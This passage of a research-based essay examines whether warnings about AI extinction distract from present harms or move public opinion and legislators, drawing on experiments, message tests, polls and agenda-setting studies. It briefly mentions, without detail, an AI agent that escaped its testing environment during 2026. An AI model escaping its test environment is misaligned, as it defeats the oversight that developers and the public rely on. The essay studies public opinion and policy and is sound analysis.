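Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether talk of AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms, a complaint that became common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* reports that the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought people worried about an AI apocalypse were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe and neglected many others. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

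The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracts ordinary readers from immediate harms. In six of the seven comparisons, people who had just read about extinction rated immediate harms slightly higher than the control group did. The exception was the second experiment, in which they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not repeat it. The article's title overstates the findings a little. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present ones.

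The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* generalises from this result, arguing that people who become worried about one danger from AI usually become more worried about the others too. The small rises in the table fit that idea, although only one is statistically solid. The post also objects to Hoes's description of extinction as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings, but points out that any bias she had ran against the result she found.

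Whether governments are distracted is harder to test with a survey. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose its subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation an open question.

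Some critics complain that talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts investment and draws effort away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that this is right only if hype and investment have increased, talk of extinction caused the increase, and the increase led people to neglect present harms. The second claim is doubtful because ChatGPT's success could have attracted the investors, and the rush to build more powerful systems could then have alarmed the people who warned of extinction.

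This is a good objection to a confident version of the complaint, but it doesn't rule out distraction, which could have happened even if critics can't prove it.

The evidence on news coverage also counts somewhat against the critics. Extinction appears in 7% of the articles about AI's negative effects, less than we would expect if it were crowding other harms out of the news. The argument in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* might imply that a preoccupation with far-off dangers hurts African readers most, but African outlets gave existential risk its lowest share of coverage and societal risk its highest, at 55.6%. These figures are averages over almost three years, so they could hide a few important weeks when extinction dominated, such as those around the Bletchley summit.

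### Which warnings move people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction don't work. They believe AI could cause extinction and want the public to demand protection from it, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead.

Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations. The team works in campaigning and communications, so it knows a lot about persuasion but also has a professional interest in the idea that the right message can change politics.

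Their main evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The test aimed to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

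Messages about jobs ranked first on average, and messages about children ranked second. The three messages about children got the most consistent scores, which suggests that wording mattered less for that theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants. Participants more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

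The result can help a campaigner choose one message, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction have no effect on people, because the method only ranks messages against each other. Even if all 18 messages would persuade people to sign a petition, one theme would still rank last.

Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction, and a single bad message can lower a theme's score. In the mental health theme, this happened with a message about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real. The other two messages in that theme averaged zero, meaning people picked them as best and worst about equally often. The extinction messages may have included a similar failure, or they may all have been weak.

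The message about jobs tested best, but it may lead people to retrain rather than write to Congress. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on Seismic's survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried about their child developing a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people care about AI mainly through problems they already have.

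They sorted the respondents into 20 groups by attitude and singled out two as the easiest to mobilise. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" worry about their own jobs and finances. "World Guardians" are older, better off and more worried about society, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI. World Guardians might respond to different messages than the rest of the public does, so a campaign aimed at them would not have to follow the national ranking.

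However, the same article says that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, roughly as many as worry about jobs or relationships. The difference seems to lie in what people are willing to do about the danger.

Google search data show a similar pattern but are less reliable. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement appeared, and hardly changed around the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI suicide" rose after news of three deaths that followed conversations with chatbots. The largest rise came in August 2025, after news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only after the news about Raine. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that his story did more to interest people in regulation than years of warnings about threats to humanity.

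That may well be right, but search data are a crude measure, as they acknowledge. Google reports searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so one large peak makes everything else look flat. People frightened of AI may also search for something other than "AI extinction", such as the name of a scientist who has just been on television.

### Do people avoid thinking about extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail, but admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI.

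The first is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg and colleagues proposed in 1986, such reminders make people anxious, and people respond by defending their self-esteem and existing beliefs. A reader told that everyone will die might therefore dismiss the message.

This explanation is probably the weakest of the three. In 2022, several laboratories led by Richard Klein reported that they could not reproduce the result of a classic experiment on the theory. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read about catastrophe became more inclined to think AI could cause one. If they were reading defensively, they should have become less inclined. The story that drew the most searches was about a teenager's death, which people would have avoided if they simply avoided the subject of death.

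The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. Psychologists have shown this many times since the 1970s, and even educated people who know about the error make it. If an AI could improve itself, each improvement might speed up the next, and anyone who expected steady progress would badly overestimate how much time was left.

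This could explain why people think the danger is remote. It explains less about the message test, because people can believe a short warning from an expert without understanding exponential growth. Similarly, most people who fear a pandemic can't calculate how fast a virus spreads.

The third reason is the self-reference effect. In 1977 Timothy Rogers and colleagues found that people remember words better after considering whether the words describe them. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this to politics, arguing that people engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. Losing a job to AI is easier to relate to than an AI takeover, because most people have had a job.

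The success of the messages about jobs fits this explanation well. The success of the messages about children fits only if "self-reference" is defined fairly loosely, because people without children also ranked them second. Perhaps people respond to any victim they can easily picture, even if they cannot imagine being that victim. If so, a campaigner could describe what a loss of control would do to one family or town instead of to humanity.

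All three explanations have trouble accounting for nuclear war, which also threatens everyone yet frightened millions of people into joining protests. Trippenbach and colleagues credit the television film *The Day After* with changing opinion and policy in 1983, but they argue that nuclear war was not abstract at the time. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. Campaigners could therefore appeal to what people remembered.

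The reply works better for Germany or Japan than for the United States. Most Americans alive in 1983 had been born after the war, and no enemy had destroyed an American city during the war. They knew about bombed cities largely from photographs, lessons and films. This suggests that the media can supply some of the experience people lack, which is close to what Daniel and Musgrave mean by "synthetic experiences".

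It also addresses only one of their three points. If people refuse to think about death, they should have refused to think about nuclear war too, no matter how well they remembered the atomic bombings of 1945.

### Concern and salience since 2023

The growth in coverage after ChatGPT was a natural test of agenda-setting. Monthly articles on the most visited sites increased more than sixfold, yet two and a half years later people in five countries still ranked AI below many other problems. Earlier surveys had also found that AI's risks had low salience. But many of the extra articles were about products and profits, and reading every day about a capable chatbot gives people no particular reason to call AI one of their country's top problems.

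Polls that repeat the same wording can show whether people's concern changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares Americans' answers from 2023 with those from about September 2026. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports similar comparisons by the Pew Research Center.

| Americans who | Earlier poll | 2026 |
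|---|---|---|
| Are liberal and concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Are conservative and concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% |
| Fear AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% (2024) | 71% |
| Are under 30 and more concerned than excited about AI | 31% (2021) | 55% |
| Are under 30 and more excited than concerned about AI | 25% (2021) | 11% |

The percentages in the first two rows are shares of liberals and of conservatives, and those in the last two are shares of people under 30.

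In late 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing. There is now strong evidence for liberals, at least, whose concern rose by 19 points, which is much too large a change to be chance. This implies that concern also rose in the public as a whole, unless it fell considerably among moderates.

News coverage doesn't obviously explain whose concern about AI changed. Up to October 2024, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, and in America they wrote about it more dramatically. If such coverage drove concern, conservatives should have become more worried, but their concern hardly changed. This doesn't rule out an effect, because the coverage may have changed after 2024 and many conservatives don't read conservative outlets. Party politics is a more likely explanation. After Trump returned to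 office and embraced the AI industry, liberals had a new reason to distrust it and conservatives had a reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

Concern about jobs rose over roughly the same period, as one would expect if worries about AI reinforce each other. The rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of extinction drives out concern about everyday harms. This comparison is only rough, because the figures come from different polls and do not show whether the same people became more worried about both.

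Several pollsters asked about extinction in September 2026, soon after Coxon's warning.

- Between 13 and 15 September, Public First asked 2,064 American adults for Politico how great a risk AI posed to humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy it, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounds the total of 63% up to "about two-thirds".
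- From 16 to 18 September, YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely.
- On 30 September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival at 73%. They were much more worried about people using AI to do harm.

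These figures show that concern was widespread in September, but not that the summer's events had raised it. To show that, a pollster would have to ask the same question shortly before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July and again after Coxon's post. The YouGov comparison begins in 2023, so it can't separate the effect of one summer from other changes over those three years. Differences in wording may also account for much of the gap between 73% and 63%, since people can be "concerned" about a "potential" threat without thinking the risk is at least moderate.

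In the polls, Americans worried more about what people would do with AI than about what AI would do by itself, even in a month when extinction was in the headlines. On this point, at least, the polls match Hoes and Gilardi's findings.

The best evidence on salience is Gallup's October polling on voters' priorities. AI may have risen from a low priority to a middling one, but months of incidents and warnings had not brought it to the top. Trippenbach and colleagues' finding about salience has therefore held up better than their finding about concern.

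It is less clear whether their October 2025 message test would come out the same way if repeated. By their reasoning, an AI agent that really had escaped its testing environment should make a loss of control easier to imagine. In the Politico poll, 48% of people favoured a pause in AI development to reduce the risks, and 31% wanted development to continue. But the message test was about what would make people act, and answering a pollster takes much less effort than writing to a representative.

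## Do politicians respond to public concern and media attention?

A politician who notices that voters are worried about AI still needs a proposal to support and enough votes to pass it. Public concern, a proposal and the votes for it often don't exist at the same time, which is one reason people can worry about a problem for years before a law passes.

### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the best-known model of this process in a 1984 book, after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applies the model to AI.

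Kingdon describes three largely independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem the government should solve, often because of an accident or a striking statistic. In the proposal stream, specialists in government, universities and think tanks work on solutions, and drop those that look unworkable, too expensive or contrary to prevailing values. The political stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office. A "policy window" opens, usually briefly, when an alarming event or a change of government gives people with a proposal the chance to join all three streams.

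In July 1962, American newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but his bill to regulate it had stalled. Congress passed a version of the bill within three months of the reports. Its best-known provision required companies to prove that new drugs work, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. Kefauver got this provision because he had a bill ready when the public became alarmed.

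ChatGPT's success surprised governments in Europe and the United States, but the European Union was already negotiating a broad AI law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so legislators could add duties for general-purpose models to it. Congress had nothing comparable when Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Several senators liked the idea, but nobody had settled who would need a licence or what a company would have to show to get one.

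Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, responded by holding nine closed-door forums, one of them partly about "doomsday scenarios". In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a roadmap instead of a bill. The roadmap asked for more money for AI research, including programmes that Congress had authorised but not fully funded. In Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, civil rights advocates complain that it put industry's interests ahead of the public's.

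The roadmap's emphasis is less surprising given that Washington's specialists had spent years working out how to speed up AI before the public became alarmed in 2023. Schiff examined 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020. They often mentioned ethics, but most of their proposals were for research funding, access to data, a larger technical workforce and military needs. They also called repeatedly for public participation, yet most of their concrete recommendations gave the work to experts from industry or government.

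Having a proposal ready is also not enough. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which drew on their report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. This is an example of specialists reworking a proposal until the person who has to sign it will accept it.

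### When news coverage moves politicians

Kingdon thought the media had little influence on what policymakers pay attention to. The media came up as important in only about a quarter of his interviews, compared with more than four-fifths for interest groups. He concluded that journalists mostly report what the government is already doing.

Other researchers disagreed with him. To find out why, *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) compared 19 studies of whether news coverage changes politicians' priorities. Almost half found a strong effect, four a considerable one, three a weak one, and four hardly any.

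The researchers disagreed largely because they counted different things. Those who found a strong effect all counted symbolic responses, such as a president's speeches and press briefings. Those who looked at laws or budgets found much less. A president can mention a story the same afternoon, but a budget needs negotiations, votes and often a coalition partner's consent. Walgrave and Van Aelst therefore expect parliaments to react to news quickly and symbolically, and governments to react slowly but with more substance. They think a quick, substantive reaction is likely only where a president has a lot of power. Biden's executive order fits this prediction reasonably well, since he signed it five months after the extinction statement, while Congress was still holding forums.

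The influence of news on politicians also depends on the subject and style of the coverage. News has more influence when the story is negative, and when it covers issues that politicians can't observe for themselves or new issues on which they haven't yet taken a position. All of this applies to AI existential risk. But coverage has less influence when it is full of "if" and "might", offers no obvious solution, or concerns a problem that is nobody's clear responsibility, which is also true of AI existential risk. An escaped AI agent suits the news better than a forecast, because every outlet can report the same event at once.

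Politicians also respond to what they assume the public thinks. Walgrave and Van Aelst consider this the main reason politicians take up issues from the news. A minister who believes that a television report has frightened voters may act on that belief even if hardly anyone watched the report. The indirect route from culture to policy therefore depends less on public opinion than it seems to, because politicians can react when they wrongly believe that public concern has changed.

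One of the 19 studies measured the effect on officials by experiment. In 1981 Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues had some members of the public and some policymakers watch a television report on fraud in home health care. Both groups then considered the problem more important, and the policymakers also thought government action was more urgent. Policy changed afterwards, but Cook and colleagues concluded that public opinion had not caused the change. The journalists had been working with congressional staff, who planned hearings before the programme aired, so looking only at the dates of the broadcast and the hearings would suggest the wrong cause.

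### Does Congress follow the public?

Researchers need to measure attention day by day to see who takes up an issue first. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas et al., 2019) did this with Twitter. The study used about 650,000 messages that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014, along with messages from four samples of users: 25,000 Americans chosen at random, 10,000 people who followed major news outlets, and 10,000 supporters of each party. Software sorted the messages into topics, and the researchers kept 46 political issues, such as gun violence and Ebola.

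They then used a statistical model that predicts each group's attention to an issue from the attention that every group, including 36 news outlets, paid to it over the previous seven days. The table shows how much more attention members of Congress paid to an issue in total over the 15 days after another group increased its attention by 10 percentage points.

| Group that raised its attention | Democrats in Congress, after a one-day rise | Republicans in Congress, after a one-day rise | Democrats, after a lasting rise | Republicans, after a lasting rise |
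|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own party's supporters | about 3 points | about 3 | about 7 | similar |
| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.25 |
| People who follow the news | 2.25 | 1.75 | 5.75 | 4.25 |
| The general public | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

Influence in the opposite direction was weaker. When Republicans in Congress raised their attention by 10 points for a day, their supporters' attention rose by only 1.25 points. News coverage also predicted congressional discussion better than the reverse.

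Barberá and colleagues conclude that members follow the public more than they lead it, but that they mainly follow their own supporters. The gap between the general public and people who follow the news is fairly small in the table but larger in practice, because ordinary users seldom tweeted about politics, and a 10-point rise in their attention to one issue would be extraordinary. Barberá and colleagues also note that their model shows only whose attention changed first, so it can't rule out a hidden common cause.

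AI was not among the 46 issues, and it had little political prominence at the time. Members of Congress followed their supporters most closely on the issues those supporters discussed most, so we should expect them to follow less closely on AI. Political scientists have long expected officials, experts and companies to settle technical issues among themselves when few voters care. William Gormley called this "board room politics" in 1986.

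However, politicians may sometimes ignore the public on such issues because they don't know what it wants. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexicans about spending proposals and sent randomly selected state legislators a letter with the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. The letter alone was enough to produce this effect, which was on policy action rather than attention. But the legislators already had a specific proposal to vote on, and policymakers usually have not had one for AI existential risk.

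*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. When the public tweeted more about AI in general or its economic benefits, members of Congress tended to do so afterwards. This pattern did not hold for AI's social and ethical effects, the category that would have included any worry about safety. About 28% of the tweets from Congress mentioned ethical questions, compared with 5% of those from the public, so members did not need the public to bring the subject up.

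The "public" in this study was also unusual. Many people who tweeted about AI before ChatGPT were probably researchers, investors or people with something to sell. If so, Schiff's result is better evidence that Congress follows the AI industry than that it follows worried voters.

### Emails to 7,300 legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that directly tested whether stories get politicians' attention. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank to email every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of the email, all of which invited the recipient to a webinar on AI that December.

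Some versions told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams, an innocent man misidentified by facial recognition software, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control version gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic and geopolitical issues or social and ethical ones.

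Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Engagement was 30% higher among legislators who received a story than among those who received the control email. Expert information worked just as well as stories, and social and ethical themes worked just as well as economic ones, whatever the legislator's party. Legislators in states with well-resourced legislatures engaged much more, as did those in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

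The 30% increase is relative, so if 10 in every 100 legislators engaged with the control email, 13 in 100 engaged with a story. Part of the difference may have arisen because the control email offered less about AI to click on. Facts and stories did equally well, which supports this explanation because it suggests that legislators wanted substance and cared little about its form.

Stories can also put legislators off. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes a series of similar trials with a fact sheet on substance use. Legislators clicked on it more often when the sender told a story about his or her own life or motives. When the story was about somebody else, they opened and answered the email less often. The story of Williams's arrest was also about somebody else, so the results are not entirely consistent. Perhaps legislators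 need an example more for an unfamiliar subject like AI than for a familiar one like drugs.

Opening an email or attending a webinar is a very mild form of attention. It takes a few minutes, nobody outside the office sees it, and it commits the legislator to nothing. An assistant may have opened the email. Sponsoring a bill takes staff time and goodwill, and it can make enemies. A legislator might also read about Williams and decide that facial recognition needs no new rules. Schiff and Schiff could learn more by checking whether the legislators who received a story later sponsored more AI bills than the control group. That comparison would still be fair because the legislators were randomly assigned.

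The experiment is often relevant to arguments about culture, but it did not test popular culture. A think tank sent true stories directly to officials, and none of the stories was about extinction. The results suggest that an anecdote can get a legislator to look at an AI issue about as well as a fact sheet can, but they don't show that a film or a song would do the same.

### How often legislators mention AI and extinction

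The average member of Congress tweeted about AI less than once a year between 2017 and 2019, based on Schiff's total. Attention then grew quickly. According to Stanford University's AI Index, members introduced 88 federal bills related to AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023, and mentions of AI in legislatures around the world nearly doubled over the same period. Those mentions rose by about another fifth in 2024. In 2025 every American state considered AI legislation, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures adopted in 38 states.

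Very little of this was about extinction. Most state measures dealt with matters such as deepfakes, chatbots and the government's own use of AI, and SB 53 was a rare exception. Mentions of extinction are hard to count because legislators often bring up the idea only to move on to something else. For example, a keyword search would record Richard Blumenthal as discussing existential risk at the Senate hearing in May 2023, because he read out Altman's 2015 remark about the threat to humanity's existence. But he then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare".

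Signing a statement is a less ambiguous response. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a call by ControlAI, a campaign group, for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The text cites the 2023 warning about extinction. ControlAI had won many of them over by briefing them in person, so their support is better evidence for the influence of lobbying than for that of non-elite media.

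Annual totals can't show whether legislators were responding to product launches, news coverage or letters from experts, because all three arrived within about six months of each other. British government documents are a little more helpful. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the government published a white paper that took a light approach to regulation and gave extinction little attention. By the end of May, after experts and company heads had raised the alarm in public and in private, ministers were talking about existential threats. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, set off by the new models and presented as a threat to humanity. The dates suggest that ChatGPT's launch alone was not enough to cause this change, although officials must have written most of the white paper before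 they had time to absorb the launch.

In Congress the opposite happened, as politicians' alarm faded but the public's did not. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes a shift in the Senate's mood, from fear towards AI's benefits, between the May 2023 hearing and another about two years later. The institute favours light regulation and welcomed the shift, but Altman's testimony supports its description. In 2025 he said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". Over the same two years, the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI went from 52% to 50%. The most likely explanation for the Senate's shift is that Republicans had won the 2024 election and wanted to beat China.

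### Do experts and politicians lead instead?

If politicians can lose interest while voters stay worried, perhaps the public mainly follows politicians and experts, who decide what the news says about AI. In 1990 the political scientist Lance Bennett argued that journalists tend to report the range of views they hear from officials. On this theory, journalists came to treat extinction as a respectable subject once people in authority disagreed about it.

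Several findings favour the theory. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford studied British newspaper and website coverage of AI in 2018 and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when scientists and executives published their statement, which journalists then reported. A gap has also opened between liberals' and conservatives' concern, and since both groups could read about the same technology, they seem to be taking their cues from politicians.

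Walgrave and Van Aelst report that during election campaigns, parties set the news agenda much more than they follow it, and that in one Australian study they generated almost 85% of campaign stories. Coverage of AI in the weeks before an election may therefore reflect the candidates' plans more than pressure on them.

The strongest evidence against the theory comes from King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks. Over the following week, people posted more about the broad policy area on Twitter, and the week's extra posts equalled about 63% of a normal day's total. Because the timing was random, no politician or event could have caused the rise. Journalists can therefore start a public discussion by themselves,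 though the experiment didn't measure whether any legislator joined in.

The two Twitter studies of Congress also count against the idea that politicians lead the public, but less than they appear to, because a politician who speaks after the public may not be responding to it. Suppose a famous scientist issues a warning on Monday, the public tweets about it that evening, and a senator's staff agree on a statement by Thursday. The model will count the senator as following the public, although both were responding to the scientist and the senator might have spoken even if the public had stayed silent.

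For AI existential risk, this third possibility fits the evidence best. Scientists and company heads usually gave the warnings, journalists spread them, and the public and politicians both reacted. Politicians did not obviously lead the public in 2023, since Sunak and von der Leyen were repeating what experts had told them. But the evidence that voters' worry led politicians to speak is also weak, and Congress's change of mood by 2025 suggests that worry alone was not enough to keep politicians' attention.

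## How could one tell whether culture changed a policy?

Saying that a film or news story changed a policy means claiming that the government would have acted differently without it, perhaps later or less firmly. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers need a proxy for it.

### Why the obvious evidence misleads

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died that September. *Godzilla*, in which bomb tests awaken a monster that destroys Tokyo, was released in November. More than 30 million Japanese people eventually signed a petition against hydrogen bombs, but the campaign had begun in the spring, months before the film, so the film reflected a fear that the campaigners already had.

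Even when a film comes before a policy change, something else may explain the change. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear power station, opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979. Twelve days later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators then tightened their rules, but the film, the accident and the experts' explanations on television all came within a few weeks, so a poll taken afterwards could not separate their effects.

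News coverage can also follow officials instead of leading them. Jonathan Mermin found that influential politicians had spoken about Somalia before television covered the crisis there, according to *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, by the economists Eisensee and Strömberg. Many people nonetheless believe that television pictures of famine pushed the United States to send troops to Somalia in 1992.

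Audiences also choose what they watch. According to Big Think, *Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's 2004 attack on George W. Bush, mostly reached Democrats and liberals who already agreed with it. A survey of people leaving the cinema would have found that they disliked Bush, but most of them had disliked him before they saw the film.

People tend to remember the films that preceded a policy and forget the others. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands its nuclear weapons to a computer, which joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world. No law followed, and few people now cite the film as an influence. If studios release at least one film a year about some danger, every law about that danger will come within a year of a film, even if the films had no influence on legislators.

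Both officials and film-makers have reasons to exaggerate a film's effect on officials. Many people still believe that Woodrow Wilson, after watching *The Birth of a Nation* at the White House in 1915, called it "like writing history with lightning". Historians have found no firm evidence that he did. The film glorified the Ku Klux Klan and faced calls for a ban, so its makers had a lot to gain from the president's apparent approval. Officials can benefit too, because crediting a film makes them sound more human than crediting a committee would.

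An experiment would avoid most of these problems, but nobody can randomly assign presidents to watch *The Terminator*. Researchers have run similar experiments with less powerful officials and shorter messages. Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), for example, used emails to state legislators. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each legislator four of them at random, to see whether the information changed the legislator's position. The bills were real, but a briefing is quite unlike a film.

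### What a national poll can detect

If 10% of adults see a film about a rogue AI and concern rises by 5 percentage points among them, national concern rises by only 0.5 points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it would not detect that rise.

Comparing polls from before and after the film is harder still, because both contain sampling error. With 1,000 people in each poll, the difference would have to reach about 4.4 points before a researcher could be reasonably confident that opinion had moved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.5 points, a pollster would need to interview roughly 157,000 people each time.

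An unchanged poll is weak evidence that a film had no effect. In a column about *An Inconvenient Truth*, Big Think reported that American opinion on climate change had moved very little in the two years after the film's release, although people who were already concerned felt more strongly. This counts against the popular claim that Al Gore's film transformed public opinion, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect on the people who saw it.

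The same arithmetic makes claims of mass influence much harder to support. A film seen by 10% of the population would have to make 44 in every 100 viewers newly concerned to raise national concern by 4.4 points directly. Effects in experiments are usually far smaller, such as the 8 points that Jones and Paris found for dystopian fiction. If national concern jumped by 12 points in the month of the release, the film could not have caused the whole rise through its audience, even if it had made every viewer newly concerned.

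Many people hear about a film without watching it. Big Think compared newspaper coverage and found that *The Day After Tomorrow* and *An Inconvenient Truth* each brought global warming more attention than a report by the UN's climate panel did. If a film works mainly by giving journalists a reason to write about its subject, its effect could be much larger than ticket sales suggest. Showing such an effect would require evidence that the coverage changed people's minds and that journalists would not have written about the subject anyway.

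An effect can also involve many people without showing up in a poll. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, an essay about his surveys on the film of that name, Leiserowitz argues that a film can have an impact "at scale" even though one film may not be enough to change the opinion of the entire public. If the film caused the whole 11-point difference he found between viewers and non-viewers, it made more than two million American adults concerned about global warming. They could matter a great deal to a campaign that knew how to reach them, but they might not matter at all if they never contacted a politician.

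### Randomising the news

King, Schneer and White randomized when news stories appeared so that other events would not confuse their results. For each experiment in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, two to five news outlets agreed to write about the same subject within a broad area such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then chose at random which week the outlets would publish in. They ran 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

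Twitter posts about the broad area rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect had roughly disappeared by the sixth. The balance of opinion also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles, and Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. These effects are large for a handful of mostly small outlets but tiny by the standards of entertainment. A new episode of the TV drama *Scandal* set off about a hundred times as much activity.

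Researchers could repeat this experiment with AI. Several outlets would prepare articles on how people might lose control of an AI system and publish them in randomly chosen weeks. To learn whether politicians respond, the researchers would need a daily record of what members of Congress say in speeches, press releases and posts, and preferably a count of the calls and letters their offices receive. The main difficulty would be time, since King and his colleagues spent nearly five years on negotiations and coordination. The outlets also couldn't use breaking news, such as an agent's escape, because the articles must be able to wait for the chosen week. And since most members seldom mention extinction, 35 pairs of weeks might be too few to detect a change.

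An article that starts a discussion doesn't necessarily change what people want the government to do. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site. They showed about 15,000 readers a copy of its homepage containing a true or a false version of a short item, and told them the truth afterwards. When the item appeared as ordinary news, 68.5% of those who read that crime had fallen answered correctly that it had, compared with 35.2% of those who read that it had risen.

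Yet the two groups felt about equally safe walking alone after dark, and similar shares favoured facial recognition cameras in public places. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap had similar results. Readers saw one item and answered immediately, so months of coverage might still change what they want. But people could learn from a news story that an AI agent had escaped without becoming more supportive of a law.

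### Natural experiments

Sometimes geography or luck determines who receives a broadcast, much as random assignment would. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment and compare people who received the broadcast with similar people who did not.

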